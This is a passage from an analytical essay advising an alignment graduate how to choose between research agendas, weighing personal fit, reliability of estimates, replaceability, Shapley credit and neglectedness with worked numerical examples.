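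Someone could ask people for ratios directly. *results of an informal survey on ai grantmaking* asked 50 people with experience in alignment to value other goods in units of one additional alignment researcher. The median respondent thought a researcher was worth $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker. But individual answers varied widely, and the survey's organiser recommended using them only as a very rough starting point. A similar survey of agendas would at least show how much people's answers differ.

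### How unequal researchers are

Researchers' output varies a great deal. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) estimates the productivity of professors at about 150 US institutions from a survey rather than by counting papers. The survey asked how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. Someone who expects to do a lot with an additional dollar or hour should be willing to give up more for it, so the answers indicate how productive people believe they are. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

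Within major fields of study, a researcher at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Within narrower fields, and after controlling for other differences, the ratio was about 29. Productivity accounted for roughly half of the variance in output. These are estimates of what researchers expect of themselves, though they correlate with publications, citations and grants. Bertolotti and colleagues regard them as a plausible upper bound. The estimates also cannot separate ability from accumulated advantages, such as a well-run laboratory.

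It would be easy to conclude that fit matters more than anything else. But the ratio of 29 compares different people in the same field, whereas the graduate has to compare one person in two fields. Someone who is brilliant at everything gains nothing from choosing by fit. What matters is the correlation ρ between people's productivity on one agenda and on the other. If productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 29 implies a standard deviation of 1.31. The standard deviation of one person's difference between the agendas is then 1.31 × √(2(1 − ρ)), which gives:

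| Correlation between the two agendas | One person's difference between them (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 3.7 times |
| 0 | 6.4 times |

Bertolotti and colleagues did not estimate this correlation, so the table only shows what different values would imply. Thinking clearly and finishing things help on any agenda, and two empirical agendas also share most of their technical skills, so the correlation between two such agendas is probably high. It may be much lower between interpretability and the mathematics of the learning-theoretic agenda, so the graduate has more reason than most newcomers to find out where they fit.

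### What early work reveals

The evidence on how well anyone can predict a newcomer's output is mostly testimony, and it is discouraging. In the comments on the grantmaking survey, someone from MATS wrote that it is very hard to know beforehand how good a participant's work will be. Even after reviewing research plans and thinking they understood people's abilities, the programme's staff had repeatedly been surprised by work that was better or worse than they expected. The same commenter guessed that researchers who fit the same description can differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more.

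MATS mentors choose participants by their own criteria and rarely compete for the same people. One commenter concluded from this that applicants can't be ranked in a single order of ability. If that is right, newcomers differ in which projects suit them, and choosing by fit can help a lot. But mentors would also choose different people if their judgements were largely random. A programme could test for this by having several mentors on one agenda rate the same applicants separately, then comparing the ratings with each other and with the applicants' later work.

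The useful measure here is reliability, the share of the variation in a set of estimates that reflects real differences and not error. If one trial project has reliability r, the average of k similar projects with independent errors has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Suppose a weekend project on an agenda predicts how well someone would do there with a reliability of 0.3. Two projects would raise the reliability to 0.46, and four would raise it to 0.63. The graduate could do four in a couple of months. Four nearly identical projects would help much less, because each would repeat the same error. The formula also applies to panels of experts, whose errors are not independent if they all learned what matters from the same list.

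A fellowship lasts longer and shows more about a newcomer's fit, but its results depend on the mentor as well as the newcomer. The mentor has often supplied the question and noticed when the work wasn't making progress. A good paper is therefore better evidence that the newcomer can carry out research than that they can choose what to work on.

### The case for choosing mainly by fit

Richard Ngo, another of FAR AI's interviewees, advises newcomers to choose among AI safety jobs mainly by personal fit, which for Ngo combines what they are really good at with what they really enjoy. Ngo thinks the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one far outweighs the other differences in impact between most pairs of these jobs. To find a good fit, Ngo recommends doing concrete work with fast feedback and seeing how quickly one makes progress.

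The main problem with this advice is that Ngo also believes success in research is very unequally distributed, both between projects and between whole research directions, most of which fail. Ngo names several directions that newcomers overrate. Someone who is five times as productive on one agenda as on any other will still do no good if that agenda would do nothing for safety even after achieving all its aims. The ratio in value between a useful agenda and a useless one is unlimited, so it can outweigh any difference in one person's fit, which is limited.

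Practice also changes a person's fit with an agenda more than it changes the agenda's value. Someone with a master's degree in machine learning will make faster progress in their first month of interpretability than in a first month of unfamiliar mathematics. Part of that gap comes from what they have already studied, and that part may have closed after three years.

Ngo's advice still holds despite these objections if newcomers cannot tell in advance which agendas are useless. The choice therefore depends on how large each difference appears to be and how far that estimate can be trusted.

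### Discounting a noisy estimate

In an invented example, a ranking implies that agenda A is 4 times as valuable as agenda B, while trial projects suggest that the graduate would be twice as productive on B. At face value, the graduate's work would be worth more on A, by 4 to 2.

However, an estimate that stands out has probably been helped by error, and the noisier the estimates, the larger the likely error. The graduate should therefore move each one back towards what they would have believed without it. If they would have assumed that the agendas were equally valuable and that they were equally suited to both, and if both the real differences and the errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the correction is

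discounted ratio = (estimated ratio)^reliability.

Say that the ranking has a reliability of 0.25, so that the errors in it have three times the variance of the real differences. Its ratio of 4 shrinks to 4^0.25, or about 1.41. With a reliability of 0.6, the fit estimate of 2 shrinks to 2^0.6, or about 1.52. B now wins, but only by about 7%, and a small change in any of the four numbers reverses the result:

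| Input | Value in the example | A wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated advantage of A in value | 4 times | above 5.3 times |
| Reliability of the ranking | 0.25 | above 0.30 |
| Estimated advantage of B in fit | 2 times | below 1.8 times |
| Reliability of the fit estimate | 0.6 | below 0.50 |

Nobody knows the reliability of a ranking of alignment agendas to within 0.05, so a calculation like this cannot decide a close case. It does show that discounting can change the choice only if one estimate is more reliable than the other. If both were equally reliable, the larger ratio would stay larger and A would still win. The argument for fit therefore depends on people knowing more about themselves than the experts know about agendas, and MATS's experience suggests that this advantage may be small. The graduate can increase it by doing more trial projects, but can do little to improve a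 survey.

The formula also leaves out the value of a long shot, because it gives a middle estimate and the average can be much higher when a few outcomes would be extremely good. If the remaining uncertainty about an agenda has a standard deviation of s on the logarithmic scale, its expected value is e^(s²/2) times the middle estimate. With s at 1 for A and 0.5 for B, A gains another factor of about 1.45 relative to B, which puts it well ahead. Someone who wants to do the most good on average should therefore lean towards the agenda whose value is more uncertain, which may not be the one experts rank higher.

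### AI agents and the skills that stay scarce

A person's fit for an agenda may not last, because AI systems are taking over parts of the work on which people now judge it. In 2026, Anthropic described automated alignment researchers built with its model Claude Opus 4.8. Each one tackles a single alignment failure, such as a weakness to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), by searching the literature, proposing a fix and testing it.

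Anthropic's scientists chose failures for which an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. They contrast these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight or getting a model to reveal what it knows, where human judges could miss an automated researcher's mistakes. The bottleneck in the work they automated had been the time human researchers spent proposing methods, running experiments and checking that the fixes held up in new situations.

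Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He argues that conceptual research is harder to automate safely than empirical research because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, which is a comparatively weak test. He also expects automated empirical researchers to help with conceptual research by testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate it. Which research is hard to automate safely may therefore change during a newcomer's career.

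Theoretical jobs are not all safer from automation than empirical ones. A computer can check a proof if someone has stated the theorem precisely enough, so proving theorems may be easier to hand over to AI than much experimental work. It is harder to check whether a definition captures what people mean by an aligned AI. The learning-theoretic agenda needs both kinds of work, and the graduate may be good at only one.

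A simple model shows how much a person's fit could change. Suppose a typical recruit spends 60% of a project on coding and running experiments and 40% on choosing questions and judging results. AI agents then cut the time everyone spends on coding and running experiments by 90%.

| | Advantage over a typical recruit before | Advantage afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as fast at coding and experiments, average at judgement | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
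| Average at coding and experiments, twice as fast at judgement | 1.25 times | 1.8 times |

The numbers are again invented, but the pattern is general. As agents speed up one part of the work, differences between people in the other part matter more. A short trial project in which a mentor supplies the question mostly tests the skill that agents make less valuable. The graduate would learn more by choosing the question themselves, or by looking for mistakes in an experiment that an agent designed and ran.

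Today's fit is also a less reliable guide to a career than to the next job. In the example above, B is no longer the better choice once the reliability of the fit estimate falls below 0.5, and a few years of rapid automation could easily push it that low. Automation would not make the published rankings more reliable. An area may score well because $10 million would bring measurable progress, which is what Anthropic's automated researchers are built to deliver. Before taking either job, the graduate should ask the team which parts of last year's work it now gives to agents and what it would still need a new person to do.

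## Replaceability: what happens if someone else takes the place

If the graduate turns down the interpretability job, the team will probably offer it to someone else, who will do much of the same work. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if you did not. It can make the value of taking a job much lower than the value of the work done in it. How much lower depends on what the other applicant would do without the job. Early career advice mostly left this out.

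### How the advice changed

Replaceability was one of the first ideas that 80,000 Hours promoted. Its standard example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the post and performed many of those operations, so the surgeon's real contribution is less than 100 lives. In the simplest version of the argument, your contribution in a post is only the difference between what you achieve and what the next applicant would have achieved, and 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that this difference was close to zero. It used the argument to favour earning to give, which means taking a better-paid job to donate more, because the next person in that job would probably have kept the money.

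Benjamin Todd took back the simple version of the replaceability argument in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The argument shows that your impact is smaller than it looks, but not by how much. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary, the second-best candidate may be a good deal worse, and the applicant you displace may do useful work elsewhere. Todd apologised for correcting the record so late, and worried that the argument had put people off jobs at effective organisations, including 80,000 Hours.

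Todd explained the revised view at more length in a podcast interview, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*. Todd divides a person's real impact by their apparent impact to get a replaceability factor. A doctor who seems to save 100 lives but really adds 10 has a factor of 0.1. Four things affect it:

- Returns diminish, so one more doctor does less good than the average doctor.
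- One more willing doctor lowers salaries slightly, and hospitals respond by hiring slightly more doctors. The total rises by something between zero and one, and Todd's guess for the average was 0.5.
- Salaries often fail to track impact, so an employer may get an outstanding researcher for the price of an ordinary one.
- The displaced person does something else.

Todd believed that the profession fixes the number of English barristers and that many more people want to join. If so, a new barrister almost always takes a place that someone else would have filled. By contrast, a recruit to a fast-growing organisation that hires everyone above a certain standard displaces nobody, perhaps for years.

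Todd concluded that replaceability might halve someone's impact, a small effect next to the other uncertainties in a career choice, and advised people to focus on personal fit and the quality of the organisation. This interview is the newest item in 80,000 Hours' archive on the topic, which begins in February 2012.

Halving the value of every option leaves their order unchanged, so Todd's advice works well for people whose options are about equally replaceable. But the graduate's two jobs may differ in replaceability. The large interpretability team probably has other good applicants, while the three people working on the learning-theoretic agenda may hire nobody if the graduate declines. If the factor were 0.2 for the first job and 0.9 for the second, the second would come out ahead even if the work in the first were four times as valuable.

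### Counting everyone who moves

The graduate can add up what everyone affected would do in each case instead of guessing a factor for replaceability. Suppose the graduate would produce 10 units of good in an interpretability post and the next applicant would produce 9. If the graduate takes the post, the applicant will produce 6 on another agenda, for a total of 16. If the graduate declines it and produces 5 elsewhere, the total will be 14.

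| | You take the post | You decline it |
|---|---|---|
| You | 10 | 5 |
| Next applicant | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 16 | 14 |

Taking the post adds 2 units, because you are 1 unit better in it than the next applicant and the applicant's alternative is worth 1 unit more than yours. Counting only your own work would wrongly give 10, and comparing only your work in the post with the applicant's would wrongly give 1.

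If the displaced applicant would leave the field, the total is 10 if you take the post and 14 if you decline, so taking it lowers the total by 4 units. Only the applicant's plans have changed from the previous case, while your own abilities and options are the same. Todd's factor, which compares taking the post with doing nothing, falls from 0.7 to 0.1.

Koehler raised a similar case in the interview. If a field has only 100 good openings and you take the last one, the person you displace has nowhere comparable to go. Todd agreed that replaceability matters more then, though the displaced person could still earn money and donate some of it.

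A displaced applicant who stays in the field may still do nothing you consider useful. *Replaceability with differing priorities* argues that someone who takes a contested post may mostly be advancing the priorities of the people they displace. If the applicant's other agenda looks worthless to you, the 6 units count as zero for you. People who think most agendas are useless therefore have more reason to avoid contested posts than people who think many agendas help.

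Someone else might also have taken the applicant's other place. Suppose this third person would have produced 5 units there.

| What happens on the other agenda | Total if you take the post | Total if you decline it | Effect of taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The place would have stayed empty | 16 | 14 | +2 |
| The third person leaves the field | 16 | 19 | −3 |
| The third person fills an empty place worth 4 | 20 | 19 | +1 |

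Your own alternative can start a chain too. If you would displace someone there, taking the interpretability post leaves that place open for them.

Comparing yourself with the runner-up for your post can greatly understate what you add, because the runner-up may take a similar post and displace someone else. Suppose a field has three equally important posts, and the other candidates would produce 9, 7 and 4 units in any of them. Without you, the total is 9 + 7 + 4 = 20. If you join and produce 10, the total is 10 + 9 + 7 = 26. You add 6 units, the difference between your output and that of the candidate who is no longer hired, even though the best of the others is only 1 unit behind you.

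A chain of displacement ends when someone fills a place that would have stayed empty or leaves the field. You can stop counting earlier if the remaining people would only swap similar jobs, or if empty places are common. If each displaced person has an even chance of finding an empty place, only one chain in eight displaces more than three people. For a rough estimate, you often only need to judge whether the field would end up with one more person doing useful work or just a different person.

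### Fellowships and hiring standards

Figures from MATS, a fellowship programme, show how competitive places have become. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors, *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The first two acceptance rates below come from a comment that someone at MATS left on their own post, *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). The third is calculated from the roughly 2,200 applications that MATS (2026) reports.

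| Summer cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 7 | 33% |
| 2025 | 98 | 57 | 4.3% |
| 2026 | 120 | 100 | about 5.5% |

The 2025 acceptance rate would be about 7% if it counted only people who completed every stage. The number of places nearly quadrupled between 2022 and 2026, while the number of applicants rose from about 94 (estimated from the acceptance rate) to about 2,200.

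A low acceptance rate does not prove that the people accepted are easy to replace, because most rejected applicants may be unable to do the work. When Open Philanthropy recruited research analysts in 2018, over 100 applicants had very strong CVs, but it gave trials to about 12 and hired five. Todd thought the foundation would have hired more if more had met its standard, since it could afford them, but admitted not knowing its reasons. Todd also said in 2020 that almost anyone good enough at AI safety research could get a job in it. If the interpretability team hires everyone who meets its standard, you and the next applicant both get in. The total is 10 + 9 = 19 instead of 14, so you add 5 units.

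Fellowships are less flexible in the short run. A mentor who can supervise two people will turn away the third, however good. But a shortage of willing mentors does not seem to limit MATS as a whole. For summer 2025, 115 prospective mentors applied, about twice as many as took part, and MATS accepted only 27% of mentor applicants for the following winter. Its budget, staff and standards for mentors probably matter more, and these can change. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year to expand its capacity, and a surplus of strong applicants may help justify such growth.

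A newcomer's post may therefore be partly additional. In the example, taking the post adds 5 units if the employer creates it for you and subtracts 4 if you displace someone who then leaves the field. Taking it raises the expected total if the chance that the post is additional exceeds 4/9, or about 44%.

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Estimating how replaceable they were would require the same figure for applicants MATS narrowly rejected. If most of those applicants also entered the field, the field probably lost little when a fellow took one of the last places.

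### How far ahead the successful applicant is

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* (2025) applies this reasoning to people who leave other careers to look for work in AI safety. Its main example is a software engineer in their mid-thirties who donates about 10% of their income and has saved enough for six months without pay. In the model, the field fills a fixed number of jobs each year with the best applicants, so each additional successful applicant displaces the weakest person who would otherwise have been hired. The gain depends on how much the applicants differ in quality.

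If their potential impact follows an exponential distribution, in which extreme talent is rare, successful applicants are on average ahead of the person they push out by the impact of an average applicant. This gap stays the same however many people apply. But the people hired get better as competition increases, so the gap becomes a smaller share of their output. With acceptance rate a, that share is

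1 / (1 + ln(1/a)).

The share is 47% at the MATS acceptance rate for 2022 and 26% at the 2026 rate. If the distribution has a heavier tail, meaning that a few applicants are far better than the rest, the gap itself grows with competition. In one such distribution, the people above any standard are on average twice as good as someone who just meets it, and the share stays at 50% however many apply. This is close to Todd's suggestion that the top candidate for a job might have twice the impact of the marginal one.

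These figures assume that employers can identify the best applicants, which the post calls optimistic. MATS's staff have often been surprised by people's later work, and when selectors are often surprised in this way, the gap between the people they choose and those they reject will be smaller.

The author also finds that, in one heavy-tailed version of the model, the field does best with about 11,600 applicants, but over 178,000 would find it worthwhile to apply. One more applicant would have to add $18,000 of good a year to make up for the donations lost in failed job searches, while another application costs the engineer only about $690. The engineer might therefore do more good by donating the money set aside for the job search, unless they have strong evidence of being exceptional.

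Nobody has measured the distribution of talent or the success rates that the model needs, so it cannot show that too many people are applying now. The author claims only that career advisers cannot tell whether their encouragement does more good than harm. The model also leaves out jobs that employers create for strong candidates, and the author says the problem is probably milder for people early in their careers. The graduate already has two offers, so the risk of a failed search no longer matters, but the effect on other applicants still does. For people still in other jobs, the author sensibly recommends applying for a few posts before resigning, and treating a rejected application for a career-transition grant as evidence against the move.

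### Independent work and new organisations

An independent researcher takes nobody's job but may still displace someone, since a grant or a mentor's time could have gone to another person. The research may also be replaceable. If another team would have published the same result eight months later, the researcher's contribution is making it available eight months sooner.

Founders can create places for other people. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field gives researchers too much status compared with the people who build organisations and training programmes. Its author runs such a programme and declares the conflict of interest. One commenter on the post argues that an employee should be compared with a reasonable replacement, but that an organisation might not exist without its founder. Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in MATS and now runs Apollo Research, says in an advertisement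 for MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without" the programme.

A new organisation's output is still not all additional. Suppose a founder hires five people who produce 8 units each, or 40 in total. If they would have produced 6 each elsewhere and nobody fills the places they leave, the organisation adds only 10 units through them. If they would otherwise have left the field, it adds all 40. Founders therefore do the most good when capable people cannot find places in the field.

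The post offers some evidence of such a shortage. Applications from mentors are growing by 50% a year and those from fellows even faster, while the number of employed researchers is growing by only 25%. But one commenter argues that large organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already absorb a lot of talent. The commenter also says the typical MATS fellow has become worse over several cohorts, while the post's author replies that mentors' ratings and coding scores have improved. The two partly disagree about what makes a good fellow, so they would probably also disagree about how many rejected applicants deserve a place.

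A founder can also be irreplaceable without being useful. One commenter sees little point in starting a fifth evaluations company or a fourth interpretability laboratory, and another thinks most attempts to found mechanistic interpretability organisations will fail. A third helped with recruitment workshops for MIRI between 2018 and 2020, and this commenter's clearest effect on any participant was that the person took a job making OpenAI's models more capable. If a founder's project does harm that nobody else would have done, the founder is responsible for all of it.

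### When people act together

All these calculations credit a person with the full difference they make. When a result needs several people, those differences can add up to more than the result itself. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. The joint project needs both of them, so if they choose it, each can claim all 15 units, and their claims add up to 30. The differences can also add up to less than the result. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so neither made a difference to whether the world got it.

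Sempere proposes measuring impact by the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the results of cooperation. Each person gets credit for what they would add when they joined a project, averaged over all the orders in which people could join.

| Order of joining | Alice adds | Bob adds |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, then Bob | 0 | 15 |
| Bob, then Alice | 15 | 0 |
| Average | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The shares always add up to the total. Alice and Bob would each get 10 for a separate project, so by this measure they should choose separate projects, which would produce 20 units in total instead of 15.

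The Shapley value also divides the credit for filling a job. Suppose an organisation has a post worth 100 units and seven qualified applicants who would otherwise do nothing. The organisation adds 100 units unless it comes first in the order, so it gets 7/8 of the credit, or 87.5 units, and each applicant gets about 1.8. (Sempere's figures of 85.71 and 2.38 are correct for six applicants.) With only one applicant, the organisation and the applicant get 50 each. As the number of applicants grows, more of the credit goes to whoever created the post.

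The method can give bad advice once other people have committed. If Bob has already paid for the joint project, Alice can complete it, for a total of 15, or fund her own project, for a total of 10. Comparing her shares of 7.5 and 10 would lead her to fund her own, which achieves less. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, had already rejected the simpler idea of crediting everyone with an equal share of the total. In one of his cases, which *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) quotes, you and three others are all needed to save 100 lives, but you could instead save 50 other people alone. Your equal share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, but if the other three are going anyway, leaving them would save 50 people and let 100 die. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley values II*, considers Parfit's objections and adds puzzles in which the Shapley value is ambiguous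 or unintuitive.

Counterfactual reasoning can handle the original example if Alice considers what Bob will do. These are the totals for each combination of choices:

| | Bob chooses the joint project | Bob chooses his own |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses the joint project | 15 | 10 |
| Alice chooses her own | 10 | 20 |

Alice should make the same choice as Bob. If she is unsure what he will choose, she should fund her own project whenever there is more than a one in three chance that Bob will fund his. Sempere is right that they could get stuck with the joint project, but only if each expects the other to choose it, and a conversation would solve that.

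A possible compromise is to divide credit only among people who have not yet decided. If only one person is still deciding, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value. If several are, the Shapley value can still mislead. Readers commenting on *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism*, which defends Shapley values, discuss three teams that each have an independent 50% chance of solving the same problem. A solution is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2.

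| Teams that try | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 − 6 = 1 |

The third team adds 1 unit of expected value at a cost of 2, so it should work on something else. But each team's Shapley share of the 7 units is about 2.3, which is more than its cost, so all three could conclude that taking part is better than doing nothing. The post's author worries that with counterfactual reasoning all three might stay out, each assuming that the other two will try. That assumption would then be wrong, and a team that knew it was alone could add 4 units at a cost of 2. Shapley values may still be a fair way to divide a prize among the teams afterwards. A newcomer deciding whether to start the third team needs to find out whether the other two are going ahead.

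## Neglectedness applied to agendas

A newcomer cannot ask every alignment researcher what they plan to work on, so a common shortcut is to look for agendas with few people on them. The reasoning comes from the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which effective altruists use to compare whole causes, such as global health and factory farming.

### From causes to agendas

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the quantitative version. The aim is to estimate how much good one more person would do on a problem, as the product of three quantities:

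- Scale, or importance: good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Solvability, or tractability: percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness: percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

The intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the good done per extra person. *Against neglectedness* objects that these terms are therefore irrelevant, and that multiplying and dividing by any unrelated number would work as well. The algebra is right, but the split still helps when people can estimate the parts more easily than the whole. Neglectedness is usually the easiest part to estimate because it only takes a head count. If 100 people work on a problem, one more is an increase of 1%.

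Neglectedness varies so much between causes that it often decides the comparison. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending at about $300 billion for global health and under $100 million for factory farming, a ratio of more than 1,000. Alignment agendas are closer in size. The graduate's two agendas are among the largest and smallest, and they differ by a factor of roughly 30 to 70.

Tractability may vary more among agendas than among causes. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that the tractability of most problems spans only two or three orders of magnitude. But an agenda is an approach to a problem, and *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a guide to errors in back-of-the-envelope ITN estimates, warns that an approach may solve only a small part of the problem no matter how many people pursue it. Some approaches solve none of it. Within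 alignment, then, an agenda's neglectedness is less likely to outweigh doubts about whether it would work.

### The simplest rule

Suppose that doubling the number of researchers on an agenda always adds the same amount of good. With n researchers, the agenda's value is then

w · log(n),

where the weight w combines scale and solvability. One more researcher adds about w/n (using natural logarithms). In the best portfolio, moving one person to another agenda cannot raise the total, so w/n has to be the same everywhere. Each agenda should therefore get a share of the researchers proportional to its weight.

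Take a field of 600 researchers and three agendas, A, B and C, with weights of 3, 2 and 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Best split | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Actual split | 450 | 100 | 50 |
| Good added by the next researcher, given the actual split | 0.0067 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |

A newcomer equally suited to all three would add three times as much on B or C as on A. To justify joining A, they would have to be three times as productive there. A is still the most valuable agenda and should remain the largest. If it had only 100 people, a typical newcomer should join it.

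In this example, 520 researchers divided in the best proportions would do as much good as the 600 do now, so crowding wastes the equivalent of about 80 people. Dividing all 600 in the best proportions would increase the field's effective size by only about 15%, even though an individual newcomer can triple their own contribution by choosing well.

A threefold difference is also small by the framework's usual standards. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale where two points mean a factor of ten, and treats a gap of three points (a factor of about 32) or less as a close call. A factor of three is about one point. If the interpretability branch has 150 people, the graduate's agendas would be about 3.4 points apart on neglectedness alone, and interpretability would need 50 times the weight to add as much at the margin.

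### When many people use the same head count

If 150 people on A see these figures and all move to B, the split becomes 300, 250 and 50, and the next researcher would add 0.010 on A, 0.008 on B and 0.020 on C. B has gone from joint best to worst. The first 120 moves raised the field's total and the last 30 lowered it, although each person had calculated correctly from the old count. The best split of the 150 would have been 100 to B and 50 to C.

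Newcomers are less likely to overshoot than people who switch from A, because they fill B without emptying A. Starting from the original split, 200 newcomers could join B and another 100 could join C before either became as crowded, relative to its weight, as A. But if all 300 joined B, it would have 400 people, and the next person would add only 0.005, less than they would on A. Newcomers could avoid most of this overcrowding without talking to each other if each chose B with probability two-thirds and C otherwise. The number joining each agenda would then typically be within about eight of the best split.

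A newcomer who needs two years of training should judge an agenda's neglectedness by how many people they expect to be working on it when they finish. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to account for future effort, but suggests considering where resources are heading and being reluctant to call any area extremely neglected. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* adds that a problem people will automate as soon as they can is likely to get much more effort later. That could apply to alignment problems with a clear benchmark, like those Anthropic chose for its automated researchers.

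### How quickly returns diminish

The logarithm has some theoretical support. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* considers a research field with many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude and is unrelated to their value. Suppose ten problems take 1 researcher-year each, ten take 10 and ten take 100, and each is worth one unit of good. The first ten units take 10 researcher-years, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each set of ten takes ten times as much work as the one before, so total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of total work.

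The argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others. It also depends on how people choose problems. Cotton-Barratt simulated a field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, in which researchers know nothing about difficulty and work on all the problems at once. When total effort doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the marginal return fell by a factor of about 1.4. Under logarithmic returns, it would have halved. He doubts that real fields behave like this, because research tends to raise more questions than it answers.

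But a slower decline would change the advice a good deal. If an agenda's value rises with the square root of n, the decline is a factor of 1.4 for each doubling. The table applies three rates to the same weights and actual split of 450, 100 and 50.

| Each doubling of an agenda divides the value of the next researcher by | Best split | Advantage of joining B over A | Advantage of joining C over A |
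|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 386, 171, 43 | 1.4 times | none |
| 2 (logarithmic) | 300, 200, 100 | 3 times | 3 times |
| 4 | about 250, 205, 145 | 13.5 times | 27 times |

If returns diminish slowly, C already has slightly more people than it should. Nobody has measured how quickly returns diminish for alignment agendas, and the rate probably differs from one agenda to another. *Against neglectedness* argues that returns diminish more slowly on larger problems because there is more to do at each level of difficulty. If so, a big agenda could stay worth joining for longer than its head count suggests. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues more generally that diminishing returns do not guarantee a higher marginal impact in neglected areas.

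### Agendas that need several people

The formula w/n is least reliable for tiny agendas, where it gives its largest values, and it becomes infinite when nobody is working on an agenda. Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic model can break down near the beginning of a field, and there are good reasons to expect returns to rise at first.

*A cause can be too neglected* (2020) describes the difficulties of starting work on a neglected problem. Its author had thought it an advantage that almost nobody worked on the welfare of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes, but came to see it as a disadvantage too. The first people have to build up knowledge from scratch, hire beginners whom nobody can mentor, and win support from people who have never heard of the problem. People starting a new alignment agenda face similar difficulties, although some knowledge and tools will carry over from existing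 agendas.

In the extreme case, one person achieves nothing alone. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) describes a farmer with lumps of hardened magma on her land, each too heavy for one person to move but light enough for two. The first worker's marginal product is zero. If the farmer assumed that a second worker would also add nothing, she would never hire anyone. She needs to compare the output of groups of different sizes.

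The same goes for small agendas. Suppose agenda D has a weight of 1 and five researchers, but produces nothing until it has 20, after which its value with n researchers is log(n/20). One newcomer adds nothing. If 30 join together, they add log(35/20), or 0.56, slightly more than the 0.52 they would add by joining B. D is therefore a poor choice for one newcomer but a reasonable one for a funder who can pay for 30 positions. A reader of *A cause can be too neglected* proposed including this in the framework by measuring neglectedness for an investment of a given size instead of for one extra person.

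Some research is useful only once it is complete. *Against neglectedness* gives vaccines and cold fusion as examples, and a mathematical theory of aligned agents might be another. If such a theory needed 300 researcher-years, three people would finish it in 100 years and four in 75. The fourth person would bring the result forward by 25 years, but that makes no difference if the field needs it within 20 years, which would take 15 people.

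In a critique of neglectedness as a measure of marginal impact, Feng argues that returns in many areas follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levelling off. If research agendas follow such a curve, the best one to join might be medium-sized. Feng's main example is solar power, which attracts enormous investment but supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity and is still becoming cheaper as it grows. Solar power is weak evidence about research, which has no production line to scale up, though shared software and experienced mentors could have a similar effect.

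80,000 Hours accepts that returns may rise at very small scales but is unsure, because the first people to try something also learn whether it is worth pursuing. *A cause can be too neglected* agrees that this information can outweigh the work of getting started. The researchers on the learning-theoretic agenda have already done some of that work, so the graduate should also ask whether those researchers have time to supervise a newcomer.

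### Agendas that are empty for a good reason

An agenda may have few people working on it because it is bad. Readers discussed this in the comments on *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis*, a post about choosing alignment research that is neither too concrete nor too abstract. One suggested that a researcher with no special preferences should look for relatively neglected directions. Someone replied that studying the Bible for insights into alignment is also relatively neglected, and that a tiny contribution to the correct approach may be worth more than work on a neglected one that is very likely wrong. The first reader then clarified that a direction is neglected only if it gets less effort than it would if the whole field's effort were distributed well, so a direction that should get no effort isn't neglected.

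This agrees with w/n, which is zero when w is zero, however few people work on the agenda. But it means that identifying neglected agendas requires an estimate of w as well as a head count, and that estimate has all the problems of expert rankings.

The estimate can be rough. Suppose C has a weight of 1 if its central idea is sound and 0 otherwise. A newcomer would add more on C than on A, in expectation, if the idea has more than a one in three chance of being sound. For an agenda with three people, the threshold is only 2%, but that figure is suspect because it relies on the logarithm, which may not apply to such a small group.

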